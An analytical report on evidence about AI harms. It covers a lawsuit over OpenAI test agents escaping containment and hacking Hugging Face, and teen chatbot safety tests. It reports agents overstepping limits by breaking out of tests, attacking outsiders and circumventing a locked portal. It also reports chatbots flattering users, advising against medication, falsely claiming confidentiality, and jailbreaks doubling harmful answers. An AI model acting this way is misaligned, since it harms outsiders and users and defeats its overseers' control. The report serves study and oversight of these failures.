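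According to Boone, OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. This reply could help the state, because OpenAI can hardly have been surprised by the problem if every laboratory knew of it. It could also help OpenAI, because a judge may doubt that ordinary care would have been enough if no laboratory could prevent the problem. The state would answer that a company unable to contain its models could have delayed the tests.

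OpenAI has also changed its practices since the attack. Lecher (2026), in *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*, quotes its August promise of more isolated test environments, restricted internet access and more monitoring of models' written reasoning. Bonta wants a judge to order changes so that they do not depend on the company's goodwill. The state also seeks the profits from the allegedly risky practices and $2,500 for each violation. Those penalties would total $200,000 if a court counted eighty losses of control as the violations, or $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled users.

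Bonta cites a November research report in which OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Consumer advocates and alignment researchers should both worry that by studying such dangers and publishing the results, a company gives future plaintiffs evidence of what it knew. Wijk and colleagues were similarly concerned that a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and they acknowledge that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. A company that never looked for the danger should not be in a better legal position than one that did. Courts can prevent this by also asking what a careful company would have discovered.

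### What consumer organizations have said

Bonta's office and the other attorneys general who took up the case enforce consumer law. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's consumer alert *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces that 15 states were demanding transparency and accountability over the Hugging Face breach. Consumer-protection officials therefore do raise loss of control, though this doesn't show whether consumer organizations do.

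Consumer groups' best-known publications contain little about AI agents that act without permission. EPIC's second *Generating Harms* report has no chapter on AI agents. The Norwegian Consumer Council's list of problems includes security and fraud, but not systems that people can no longer correct or stop. When consumer groups do address agents, they are mainly concerned with agents that shop. BEUC's checklist for the Digital Fairness Act covers AI systems that make contracts, and Consumer Reports' Loyal Agents project examines whether an agent serves its user.

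Public Citizen's *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission* comes closer to the subject. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that Ralph Nader founded in 1971, urged Bonta in 2024 to investigate whether OpenAI still deserved its non-profit status. Its evidence included an allegation in Elon Musk's lawsuit that OpenAI had stopped publishing details of how it trained its models. The group was asking who controls OpenAI, not whether OpenAI can control its models, though who controls the company may affect how much effort it puts into controlling them.

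This evidence supports "rarely" only as a description of what consumer groups emphasize. Some of the publications are from 2023 and 2024, well before the incidents, and BEUC's checklist concerns a law about selling. An organization may have discussed loss of control elsewhere, such as in a letter to legislators or a response to a government consultation. The omission of the danger from a report on elections and privacy is also poor evidence that its writers think the danger is imaginary.

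### Reasons for the narrower focus, and the reply

Consumer organizations rarely raise these concerns partly because of how they work. They hear from customers, and someone who got bad medical advice from a chatbot is more likely to complain than someone whose address an unknown agent may have read. They also test products they can buy, and the experimental OpenAI model that did most of the hacking in July was not for sale.

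Even an invitation to investigate might create problems for consumer groups. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, but they accepted free use of its models, which they estimate was worth about $400,000, or roughly a twentieth of BEUC's 2024 income. Organizations that refuse corporate support, such as EPIC and Fairplay, would have to decide whether such access counts as a gift.

Consumer groups also have a political reason for rarely raising these concerns. Fergusson and colleagues want the public to focus on companies' decisions, and talk of machines escaping human control can draw attention away from the managers who decided to run the test. Bonta objects to the word "rogue" for this reason. An advocate with a small staff may also reasonably focus on injuries that have already happened.

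Alignment researchers can accept most of this and still object to the conclusion. The damage from an incident depends partly on luck, and the agent's behavior may better predict the next incident. The Decoder lists questions that METR wants investigators to answer after an incident, including whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether particular training runs reinforced the behavior. Counting victims or testing the finished product would not answer these questions.

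The danger also extends beyond the laboratory. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had already offered to some customers, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity in the Hugging Face attack, by Greenblatt's estimate. Because that share is small and the test conditions were unusual, it does not mean that customers' agents were breaking into other companies. But the proposed European rules on shopping agents rely on the agent asking before it buys. An agent that works around a locked portal to continue its research might also ignore a buyer's refusal and make the purchase anyway, which would give the buyer an ordinary consumer complaint.

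## What each side accepts as evidence

Consumer organizations mainly ask whether a product can injure its users. They rely on complaints, surveys, court records and simulated-user tests, in which researchers pose as a customer, patient or child and record how the product responds. Alignment researchers ask what causes a behavior and how often it occurs, so they prefer controlled experiments, repeated evaluations and cases designed to expose a particular fault. For example, if an AI agent bought something a shopper had told it not to buy, she could complain to a regulator with a single receipt. An alignment researcher would want to repeat the purchase several hundred times, with and without the instruction, to learn how often the agent ignores it and why.

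One well-documented failure can prove that a product can injure someone, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens. Consumer testers also consider frequency, but they tolerate fewer failures when the possible harm is more severe. *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, from Common Sense Media's testing arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. A severe harm is enough for the worst rating, "unacceptable", even if it is "infrequent". Because a missed crisis can be fatal, the institute asks for "vigilance rather than precision" and currently requires a product to detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures.

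### Five therapist characters

Hengesbach and Winters (2026), in *No license required*, tested the kind of chatbot that the Consumer Federation of America had complained about in 2025. They picked four therapist characters and one psychiatrist character from the most-used characters on Character.AI. One researcher posed as an adult with anxiety and depression who was unhappy with a psychiatrist and with the antidepressant Prozac, and held one conversation of roughly 100 to 200 messages with each character.

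Two of the five characters eventually gave the user a plan for coming off the drug, and one of them suggested the user "forget the professional advice for a moment". All five claimed the conversation was confidential, although Character.AI's terms allow it to share user data with third parties.

Five conversations are far too few to estimate a failure rate. Even if the characters had been a random sample, two failures out of five would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. Hengesbach and Winters describe their work as an investigation of what such a conversation can look like, and do not claim to estimate a rate. The conversations are good evidence for that purpose. They are also useful to a regulator, who can check the promise of confidentiality against the company's terms.

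The evidence about cause is weaker. At the 68th message, one therapist character recommended tapering only under a doctor's guidance, but about 30 messages later it supplied a tapering schedule itself. Hengesbach and Winters conclude that safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on, and quote OpenAI's admission that its own safeguards can be less reliable in long exchanges. But their user had also become more determined to stop the drug, so either the length of the conversation or the user's insistence could explain the change. An experimenter would separate the two by asking the same question near the start of one conversation and after 90 harmless messages in another.

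### ChatGPT for Teens

A much larger test covered ChatGPT for Teens, a collection of settings, prompts, filters and interface features that ChatGPT turns on for users it estimates are 13 to 17. OpenAI launched it on 18 August 2026. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers ran more than 4,000 prompts on the finished product, about half before the launch and half after. The institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

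The strongest part of the assessment concerns mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists reviewed 390 prompts and decided that 201 warranted a crisis resource. The testers then sent the same prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds before and after the launch.

| The answer included | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
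| Any hotline, professional or general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The psychiatrists judged the prompts beforehand, so they could not adjust the standard to fit the answers. After the launch, ChatGPT made fewer than three-quarters of the warranted referrals, well short of 95%. It generally did not supply methods of self-harm, so most of its failures were omissions.

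The evidence that the teen mode made referrals worse is weaker. The fall from 77% to 74% is about six prompts out of 201, which could easily be chance. The fall in hotlines is about 20 prompts, which is harder to dismiss. But the institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the new settings might not be responsible. The institute also did not calculate how often its reviewers agreed with one another.

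OpenAI disputed the results, saying its own larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 during the period (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). If OpenAI was counting displays, both findings could be true. Suppose teenagers disclosed 10,000 crises before the launch and ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of its answers, for a total of 3,300 displays. If they disclosed 20,000 crises after the launch and ChatGPT named a hotline in 23% of its answers, the total would rise to 4,600, even though a teenager who disclosed a crisis had become less likely to see a hotline.

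The two sides also disagreed about parental alerts. Testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account and discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. No parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. The institute found that some, though not all, of its accounts had been linked for longer than that, but it does not say how many. Only the accounts linked for longer can show whether the alerts detect a crisis. The results from the others still matter to parents, because OpenAI added the three-hour requirement to its help page only after reviewing the assessment.

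The test of age prediction has a similar problem. Testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds, wrote about middle school and said they were 13, but ChatGPT did not switch them to teen mode during the seven-day test. OpenAI told Fried that its system can take up to two weeks and gives users some added protection in the meantime. The test therefore shows that a child can spend a week on an adult account, but it was too short to show whether the system would eventually catch them.

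Other disagreements are about what a safeguard is for. A teenager can leave a parent's scheduled Study Hours by deleting a prefix from the message. The institute counted this as a failure, while OpenAI said it had deliberately made the feature flexible. A survey of what parents thought they were setting might resolve this disagreement, but more testing would not.

In *Making AI safety evaluations smarter*, Torney concedes on the institute's behalf that simulated users have another weakness, because a researcher running a test account does not use the product day to day as a teenager would. A model may also respond differently if it recognizes a tester. Torney adds that many evaluations do not test the finished product, because they send prompts directly to the model.

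### The reported 41% failure rate

In November 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse and misinformation, published *Safety Not Found*, a test of ChatGPT with simulated children. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) says that 41% of responses were harmful, and that the share rose to 82% when researchers used simple techniques to get around refusals. The article does not give the number of prompts or the criteria for a harmful answer, and it gets the center's name wrong. Anyone relying on the 41% figure should check it against the report itself.

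If the researchers changed only the wording of their requests, the rise from 41% to 82% may be more informative than either figure alone. It would then be a controlled comparison showing that the protection depends heavily on how a child phrases a question, though not how many children phrase questions that way.

The center's earlier study shows why the number of prompts matters. In August 2025, its researchers invented three 13-year-olds and wrote 20 prompts for each, as Vilcarino (2025) described in *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis*. Altiorem's *Fake friend* reports that 638 of 1,200 responses, or 53%, were harmful. That is 20 responses for each of the 60 prompts. Repetition gives a good estimate of how the model answers those prompts but adds little about other questions. The margin of error would be about 3 percentage points with 1,200 independent questions but about 13 points with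 60, and the 13-point figure assumes the researchers drew the questions at random from what teenagers ask.

The 1,200 responses also came through the programming interface that developers use, not the consumer app, so the difference between 53 and 41 does not show that ChatGPT became 12 points safer. How answers are classified can matter too. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* noted that the chatbot also frequently gave helpful information, such as a crisis hotline. An answer with dangerous instructions is still dangerous if it includes a hotline, but a single percentage cannot distinguish it from one that contains only the instructions.

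Such tests can have legal consequences before anyone settles these questions. The center says its earlier research is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Newsroom America.

### Complaints, lawsuits and incident lists

Complaints come from real people, so they are a useful check on tests that use invented ones. *People Who Say They're Experiencing AI Psychosis Beg the FTC for Help* (2025) describes 200 complaints mentioning ChatGPT that WIRED obtained, all sent to the FTC between January 2023 and August 2025. Most were about ordinary problems, such as disappointing answers or subscriptions that were hard to cancel. A handful alleged serious psychological harm. In one, a mother reported that ChatGPT was advising her son, who was having delusions, not to take his medication.

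Two hundred complaints about a product that then had some 800 million weekly users is one for every four million users. This rate is a poor measure of harm, because few people with a bad chatbot experience think of writing to the FTC, and someone who believes a delusion is especially unlikely to report it. Nor is each complaint a confirmed injury, since the FTC does not usually verify complaints before recording them. Complaints are most useful for identifying what to investigate.

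Court records can be much more detailed. Families who sue may have the full conversation, and a court can order the company to hand over internal documents. Hengesbach and Winters describe several lawsuits over deaths that followed long conversations with ChatGPT or Character.AI's chatbots. A complete log can show what a chatbot told a person in danger, but a complaint contains allegations, and a settlement may end the case before anyone tests them. In January 2026, Character.AI agreed to settle five such suits on terms that were not immediately public. Lawsuits also involve the worst outcomes, so they cannot be used to estimate how many people had similar conversations without being harmed.

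Incident databases cover a wider range of harms. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), Li, Bickersteth and colleagues combined two public databases and found 499 incidents in which a generative system was at fault. Two researchers coded who was affected and what went wrong, and they could assign more than one failure to an incident.

| Failure | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 198 |
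| Problematic collection or use of data | 86 |
| Undisclosed or unwelcome use | 80 |
| False statements presented as fact | 56 |
| Failure of safety guardrails | 13 |

Most of the incidents harmed people who had not used the system, such as the subjects of fake pornographic images. This is evidence against judging AI products only by what happens to their customers. It also complicates alignment researchers' focus on systems that pursue the wrong goal, because the most common failure was a person using the system to hurt someone.

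Li and colleagues acknowledge that the counts do not show how common these harms are. Journalists report a striking deepfake more readily than a faulty safeguard, and companies are not required to publish problems they find in testing. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, add that developers have little incentive to report harms that could expose them to lawsuits. Both databases also define an incident as a single event, so dependence that develops over a year is unlikely to appear in them.

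When reports lacked facts, the coders assumed the worst case, so some of the harms may not have happened. For example, when a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, the coders assumed that the decision was wrong. Assuming the worst is reasonable in a catalog of what could go wrong, but it makes the 499 incidents a poor count of proven injuries. Li and colleagues also say that they often could not infer what caused a harm from the information available.

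### An evaluation by OpenAI

In October 2025, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which compares two versions of GPT-5 on the same set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. An automated grader rated 91% of the updated model's answers as compliant with OpenAI's rules, compared with 77% for the earlier version. The failure rate fell by about three-fifths, from 23% to 9%.

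Alignment researchers prefer this kind of comparison. Since the conversations stayed the same and the model changed, the improvement probably came from the update. OpenAI could rerun the test after every change, whereas Torney says a full assessment by the Youth AI Safety Institute can take weeks, during which the product may change.

The 9% comes from conversations that OpenAI chose because they were difficult, so it does not measure how often ChatGPT fails people in a crisis. ChatGPT may do better in ordinary conversations, but it may do worse when people raise real problems in ways OpenAI did not anticipate. OpenAI also wrote the rules that defined a good answer and built the grader, and an answer can comply with the rules without helping the person who reads it.

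Clinicians who reviewed a separate sample of answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. If experts disagree on about a quarter of the answers, then in consumer tests too, a difference of a few percentage points between two products may reflect who did the grading.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators with access to a company's systems could check such figures. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR employees had received access similar to its own staff's. In November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models.

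| Evaluator | Access | Company's power over the report |
|---|---|---|
| Youth AI Safety Institute, testing ChatGPT | Ordinary accounts | Can correct facts before publication; no editorial say |
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | Cannot veto it; can require narrow redactions |
| Four organizations at OpenAI | Within an agreed scope for each | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

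An embedded evaluator may be able to trace a behavior to its cause by reading training records and internal logs, while a consumer tester with an ordinary account can only guess at the cause. But the company decides which evaluators get access, and OpenAI requires each one to agree on a scope with it. A limit on scope can matter more than the company's power to edit the findings. When METR's staff investigated the Hugging Face attack, their agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, so they had no findings on that subject for OpenAI to redact.

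Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. "Independent" therefore doesn't always mean the same thing, and the terms are worth checking for each report. Funding also matters, since AI companies help fund even the Youth AI Safety Institute.

Transluce works with both OpenAI and the Youth AI Safety Institute, so consumer testers and embedded evaluators are not entirely separate. An organization in that position could look inside the company for the cause of a failure that testers found on a teenager's account, if its agreements with both allowed it.

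### Rare for one user, common among a billion

In the same document as its evaluation, OpenAI also estimated how many users show signs of a crisis in a given week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time and more than a billion by September 2026. The following totals are the published rates multiplied by the number of users, assuming the rates have not changed since 2025.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Out of 800 million | Out of 1 billion |
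|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

Adding up the rows could count the same person three times. Multiplying the weekly figures by 52 would not give a yearly total, because many of the same people probably return each week.

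OpenAI called conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent rare. About one weekly user in 670 has such a conversation, so a researcher who read the conversations of 1,000 randomly chosen users would expect to find one or two of these users. Evaluators construct difficult cases because a random sample would contain too few to study.

Hengesbach and Winters instead cite an estimate that "hundreds of thousands" of ChatGPT users a week are in a mental-health emergency. Consumer advocates have good reason to care about the total because, as the Youth AI Safety Institute points out, a failure rate that might be tolerable in a niche product can reach an enormous number of children in one used by millions. A government also needs the total to decide how many crisis counselors to fund, though an engineer comparing two models needs the rate.

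Neither figure counts people harmed by ChatGPT. Estimating that number would also require knowing how often ChatGPT responds badly to someone in crisis and how often a bad response makes things worse. If ChatGPT mishandled conversations with 1% of the 1.5 million people who show signs of suicidal intent each week, that would be 15,000 people. The 9% figure comes from deliberately difficult cases, so it should not be used in the same calculation to produce an estimate of 135,000.

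The count of people in crisis is also uncertain, because small errors can change it substantially when a condition is rare. Suppose 1,000 of every million users are in crisis and the detection system finds 900 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.06% of the other users, it adds about 600 people. The company would then report 1,500 per million, or 0.15%, and two in five of the people it counted would not be in crisis.

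### Why distress among users does not prove harm

A published rate of distress among ChatGPT users does not show how much distress the chatbot caused. People also turn to ChatGPT because they are already unwell, so the rate combines people it made worse, people it may have helped and people it did not affect. Similarly, nearly everyone who calls a suicide hotline is in distress, but this is not evidence that hotlines cause suicidal thoughts.

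To find the product's effect, one has to compare the rate with what it would have been without the product. Suppose, for simplicity, that everyone in crisis tells ChatGPT and 150 of every 100,000 users are in crisis in a given week.

| In crisis if ChatGPT did not exist | In crisis now | Effect among a billion users |
|---|---|---|
| 140 per 100,000 | 150 per 100,000 | 100,000 more people in crisis |
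| 150 per 100,000 | 150 per 100,000 | No net change |
| 160 per 100,000 | 150 per 100,000 | 100,000 fewer people in crisis |

OpenAI would publish the same 0.15% in all three cases. Even if a study found no net change, the chatbot could have done serious harm, for example by rescuing 50,000 people and endangering another 50,000. The people it endangered would still have a claim to compensation, even though it had helped others.

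The same objection applies to anyone who cites the low rate to reassure the public, because the 0.15% figure is not proof that ChatGPT is safe or that it causes crises. A company can also be at fault without having caused the original distress, for example if its chatbot gives dangerous instructions to someone already in crisis.

### A study both sides could accept

Consumer testers and alignment researchers could begin with a joint test. Clinicians both groups trust would write 400 cases and decide in advance which ones warrant a referral. About half the cases should not warrant one, because otherwise a chatbot could score perfectly by giving everyone a hotline. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT offered a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about attention-deficit disorder that did not need one. The clinicians would keep the cases secret from the chatbot's developer and grade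 the answers without knowing which version of the chatbot produced them.

Testers would run each case in the finished product and in the model without its product settings, both at the start of a conversation and after 100 harmless messages. With ten repetitions, that makes 16,000 conversations. If the model alone made 95% of the warranted referrals and the finished product made 75%, the prompts, filters or other settings would probably be at fault. If both did well at the start and badly after 100 messages, that would be good evidence that long conversations weaken the safeguards.

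A second stage would measure what happens to real people. OpenAI rolled out its teen mode gradually, and a company that has to release a safeguard in stages could choose the order at random. Researchers could then compare users who had the safeguard with those still waiting for it, during the same weeks and with the same underlying model. This would avoid the main weakness of the institute's comparison. If the company could give everyone the safeguard at once and had good reason to think it would save lives, holding it back would be unethical.

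The trial should measure an outcome other than the chatbot's words, such as emergency treatment for self-harm. If 300 of every 100,000 teenagers normally needed such treatment during the trial, researchers would need about 500,000 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 270. No consumer organization could recruit that many, but a company with a billion weekly users might. Families would have to consent, and hospitals could match the records and return only totals. Families who agreed might differ from those who refused, so the result might not apply to every teenager.

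The trial would show whether a safeguard prevents injuries, but not whether teenagers would be better off with no chatbot. Comparing teenagers who have used chatbots with those who haven't is becoming difficult because 67% of Americans aged 9 to 17 have already used one, according to Youth AI Safety Institute research.

Both groups would need to publish the grading rules for the cases and the main outcome they plan to measure before seeing any results. The company could remove personal details and security information from the report, but it would have to mark each removal, and it could not delay publication past an agreed date. Every percentage should appear with the number of people or conversations it is based on.

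## Present injuries and possible catastrophes: whether they are one problem

Better evidence about how chatbots affect teenagers would help a regulator protect them, but it would not settle whether to spend the same money on preventing a disaster that may never happen. People who study AI harm or campaign against it disagree about that choice.

Some argue that present injuries should take priority because they are certain. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely and argues that the main concern should be suffering that existing or imminent technology can cause. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find similar views in statements by Timnit Gebru, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch and the editors of *Nature*. *Humanity in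 the Age of AI* (2025) argues for redirecting governance toward job losses, bias and the concentration of computing power.

Others put possible catastrophes first because of their size. In 2023 Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks, said that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called the prospect of machines smarter than people "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Silva (2026) quotes both men critically in *Whose Safety?*. A weaker version of this view is more common. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which Noema quotes, asked governments to treat extinction from AI as a priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, but did not rank it above fraud or discrimination.

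A third view is that the two are one problem because the same commercial incentives and weak accountability produce both. On 16 September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations wrote to Senate leaders that AI companies had released products that endanger users and had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. The groups gave both as reasons to stop companies from setting their own safety rules. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) ask whether researchers could place today's biased algorithms and a future loss of control on a single continuum of unequal power and shrinking human agency.

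### How each side adds up harm

The two sides calculate harm in more similar ways than their rhetoric suggests. US unfairness policy counts a small loss to very many people as substantial, while arguments about catastrophe multiply a small probability by an enormous loss. An example of the first would be an AI subscription service that hides a $5 charge from 40 million customers, and an example of the second would be a 1-in-1,000 chance of an AI-driven cyberattack that does $1 trillion of damage.

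| Invented case | Sum | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Overcharge, 40 million customers | 40 million × $5 | $200 million |
| Overcharge, 4 million customers | 4 million × $5 | $20 million |
| Attack, 1-in-1,000 chance | 0.001 × $1 trillion | $1 billion |
| Attack, 1-in-100,000 chance | 0.00001 × $1 trillion | $10 million |

The company can check its billing records to see how many customers paid the overcharge, and so how large the total is, but nobody can look up the probability of the attack, which its expected loss depends on. If 40 million customers were overcharged, the attack is the larger problem only if its probability is above 1 in 5,000. For an event that has never happened, there is rarely enough evidence to tell whether the probability is that high.

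Both sums also assume that only the total matters. If so, taking $5 from each of 40 million people is as bad as taking $200,000 from each of 1,000 families. Most people would disagree, since a family that loses $200,000 may lose its home, while losing $5 is a nuisance. Anyone who objects to the consumer sum for that reason should be equally wary of treating a 1-in-1,000 chance of a trillion-dollar loss as equivalent to a certain loss of a billion dollars.

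But the two sides use their totals differently. The Federal Trade Commission needs the total only to show that an injury is large enough to act on, and does not have to rank it against other injuries. A remote chance of disaster would probably not count as a "likely" injury, however large the disaster. Campaigners who say that catastrophe should come first are ranking dangers, which requires better numbers than showing that an injury passes a threshold.

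A ranking should also consider how much harm the money would prevent. If a refund order recovered 90% of the overcharge, customers would get back $180 million. To match that, a safety program would have to lower the chance of the attack from 100 in 100,000 to 82 in 100,000, and no experiment could confirm that it had. If the chance started at only 1 in 100,000, even eliminating it would reduce expected losses by only $10 million.

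Multiplying probability by loss can give absurd results when the possible loss is human extinction. If the loss includes everyone who might ever have been born, it is so large that almost any probability is enough to make preventing it the top priority. This problem is called "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow. By this calculation, you should hand it over, however little you believe him. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026), which applies the same calculation to speculative hypotheses in physics, notes that the results would still be very large if its probabilities were a thousand times too high. They would justify research unless Pascal's mugging is a reason to scale the impact down.

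Many AI researchers would reply that the probabilities are not tiny. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of outcomes such as human extinction at 5%. A 5% chance is large enough to take seriously without relying on Pascal's mugging. The dispute is then about whether the estimate deserves any confidence. One of the main arguments behind such estimates is that a capable system will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges recent versions of that argument and contends that, because governments have taken an interest in the risk, the case for it must be correspondingly strong.

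The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 are limited evidence in this dispute. They show that agents can escape a test and attack outsiders without being told to, which makes it harder to dismiss loss of control as science fiction, but they do not establish how likely such an escape is to kill large numbers of people.

*Big bang, low bar* answers the *Nature* editors, who had urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. It argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. This is a sound reason for some people to work on catastrophic risk, but it does not show that their work should come before everything else.

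Experts have not agreed on an order either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts each picked, from 24 risks, the three that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was picked by only 26.8% of them, followed by the centralization of power at 23.5% and disinformation at 22.1%. Overreliance and unsafe use, the category closest to many complaints about chatbots, ranked eighth in these picks but twentieth when specialists rated severity.

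### Whether the causes are the same

Two episodes at OpenAI support the view that present injuries and possible catastrophes are one problem. In April 2025 the company overruled its expert testers and released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, and in July 2026 it ran hacking tests in an environment that failed to contain its agents. Although one is a consumer complaint and the other a loss of control, in both cases the company alone decided that its precautions were good enough, and people outside it bore some of the consequences. Mandatory independent review could have helped in both cases.

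Present harms may also make catastrophes more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing systems, though well short of human-level intelligence, could affect existential risks from other sources. For example, if AI-generated falsehoods led many people to distrust health authorities, a future pandemic could kill more people.

But some harms have little in common. Instacart's price tests ran as intended, so research on controlling AI agents would not have helped the shoppers. A rule against hidden fees would not stop someone who wants to kill people with an engineered virus. Even when harms share a cause, regulators still have to set priorities. An agency with ten investigators must decide how many should look into fake therapists and how many into laboratory tests. The view that these harms are one problem is most convincing about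 who should set and enforce the rules, and weaker as an account of technical causes.

### How separate the researchers are

Three recent studies measure the distance between AI ethics researchers, who work on present harms, and AI safety researchers, who work on advanced systems. AI safety includes alignment research but is broader. The studies do not provide evidence about consumer organizations, which seldom publish at machine-learning conferences.

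Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. Much of the collaboration between the two communities depended on a small group of authors. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors from the network, the share of collaborations within one community rose to 90.7%.

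In the same data, 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had used terms from both the safety list and the ethics list. Shared terms are weak evidence of shared concerns, but this overlap suggests that the two subjects are less separate than the teams working on them.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared what AI ethics and AI safety researchers study, using 3,555 papers in roughly equal numbers from each field. Researchers in both fields worry about models that nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks, deliberate misuse and weak governance, and try to teach systems human values. Racial disparity, facial recognition and the lack of any way to contest an automated decision appeared almost only in ethics papers, while catastrophic risk, tampering with reward signals and self-improving agents appeared almost only in safety papers.

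They also used a language model to judge how each paper dealt with the other field. It classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Of the remaining 163, 72 mentioned the other field's concerns alongside their own without integrating them, 59 tried to connect the two, and 32 attacked the other field's framing. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to attack the other field's framing, but only 1.5% of them did.

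The 95.4% figure does not measure hostility. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the dispute, but their method counts any paper that does not discuss the other field as disengaged. Someone who wrote about image classifiers and noisy data may have had no reason to bring up the dispute. The classifications are also uncertain, because the researchers' own scores at first agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their answers.

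Silva's *Whose Safety?* shows how much the definition of safety matters. It examines 69,290 papers accepted by ten conferences. The share of papers on safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, slightly more than the share on ethics. Only 11% of the safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics abstracts. None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities.

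The gap between 11% and 78% results partly from the study's definitions. The study defines ethics research as work on harms that AI causes to people and groups, so most of it mentions such harms, as expected. It also does not count catastrophic risk alone as a social harm, so a paper on preventing a lethal engineered virus could count as mentioning no harm to people. Silva acknowledges that the definitions are a design choice. They follow the narrow meaning of safety in companies' own frameworks, because that meaning determines which risks make a company act. Most of those frameworks have no threshold for discrimination, though Nvidia's covers "unlawful discrimination at scale".

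Only 28 of the study's 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about controlling AI systems, deception by models, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Interpretability, attacks on models and alignment training made up 72%. The count leaves out the preprints and blog posts where safety researchers often publish, and concern about catastrophe may also motivate work on interpretability. Still, these conference papers give little support to critics' claim that safety researchers write only about catastrophe.

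### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harm

Critics often claim that warnings about extinction draw attention and money away from people whom AI is hurting now. As Swoboda and colleagues set out the argument, the warnings are supposed to do this by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, helping companies steer public discussion toward the future, and leading politicians to legislate for future systems.

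Risto Uuk and his co-authors doubt that the evidence supports the causal claims. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success could explain both the investment and the fear. They add that more investment could also pay for work on present problems. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the answer, but readers can check the reasoning themselves.

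Hoes and Gilardi tested part of the claim in three experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. All then rated AI's risks. The headlines about the threat to humanity raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their effects on ratings of immediate harms were less consistent.

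| Rating of immediate harms | First test | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they happen (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

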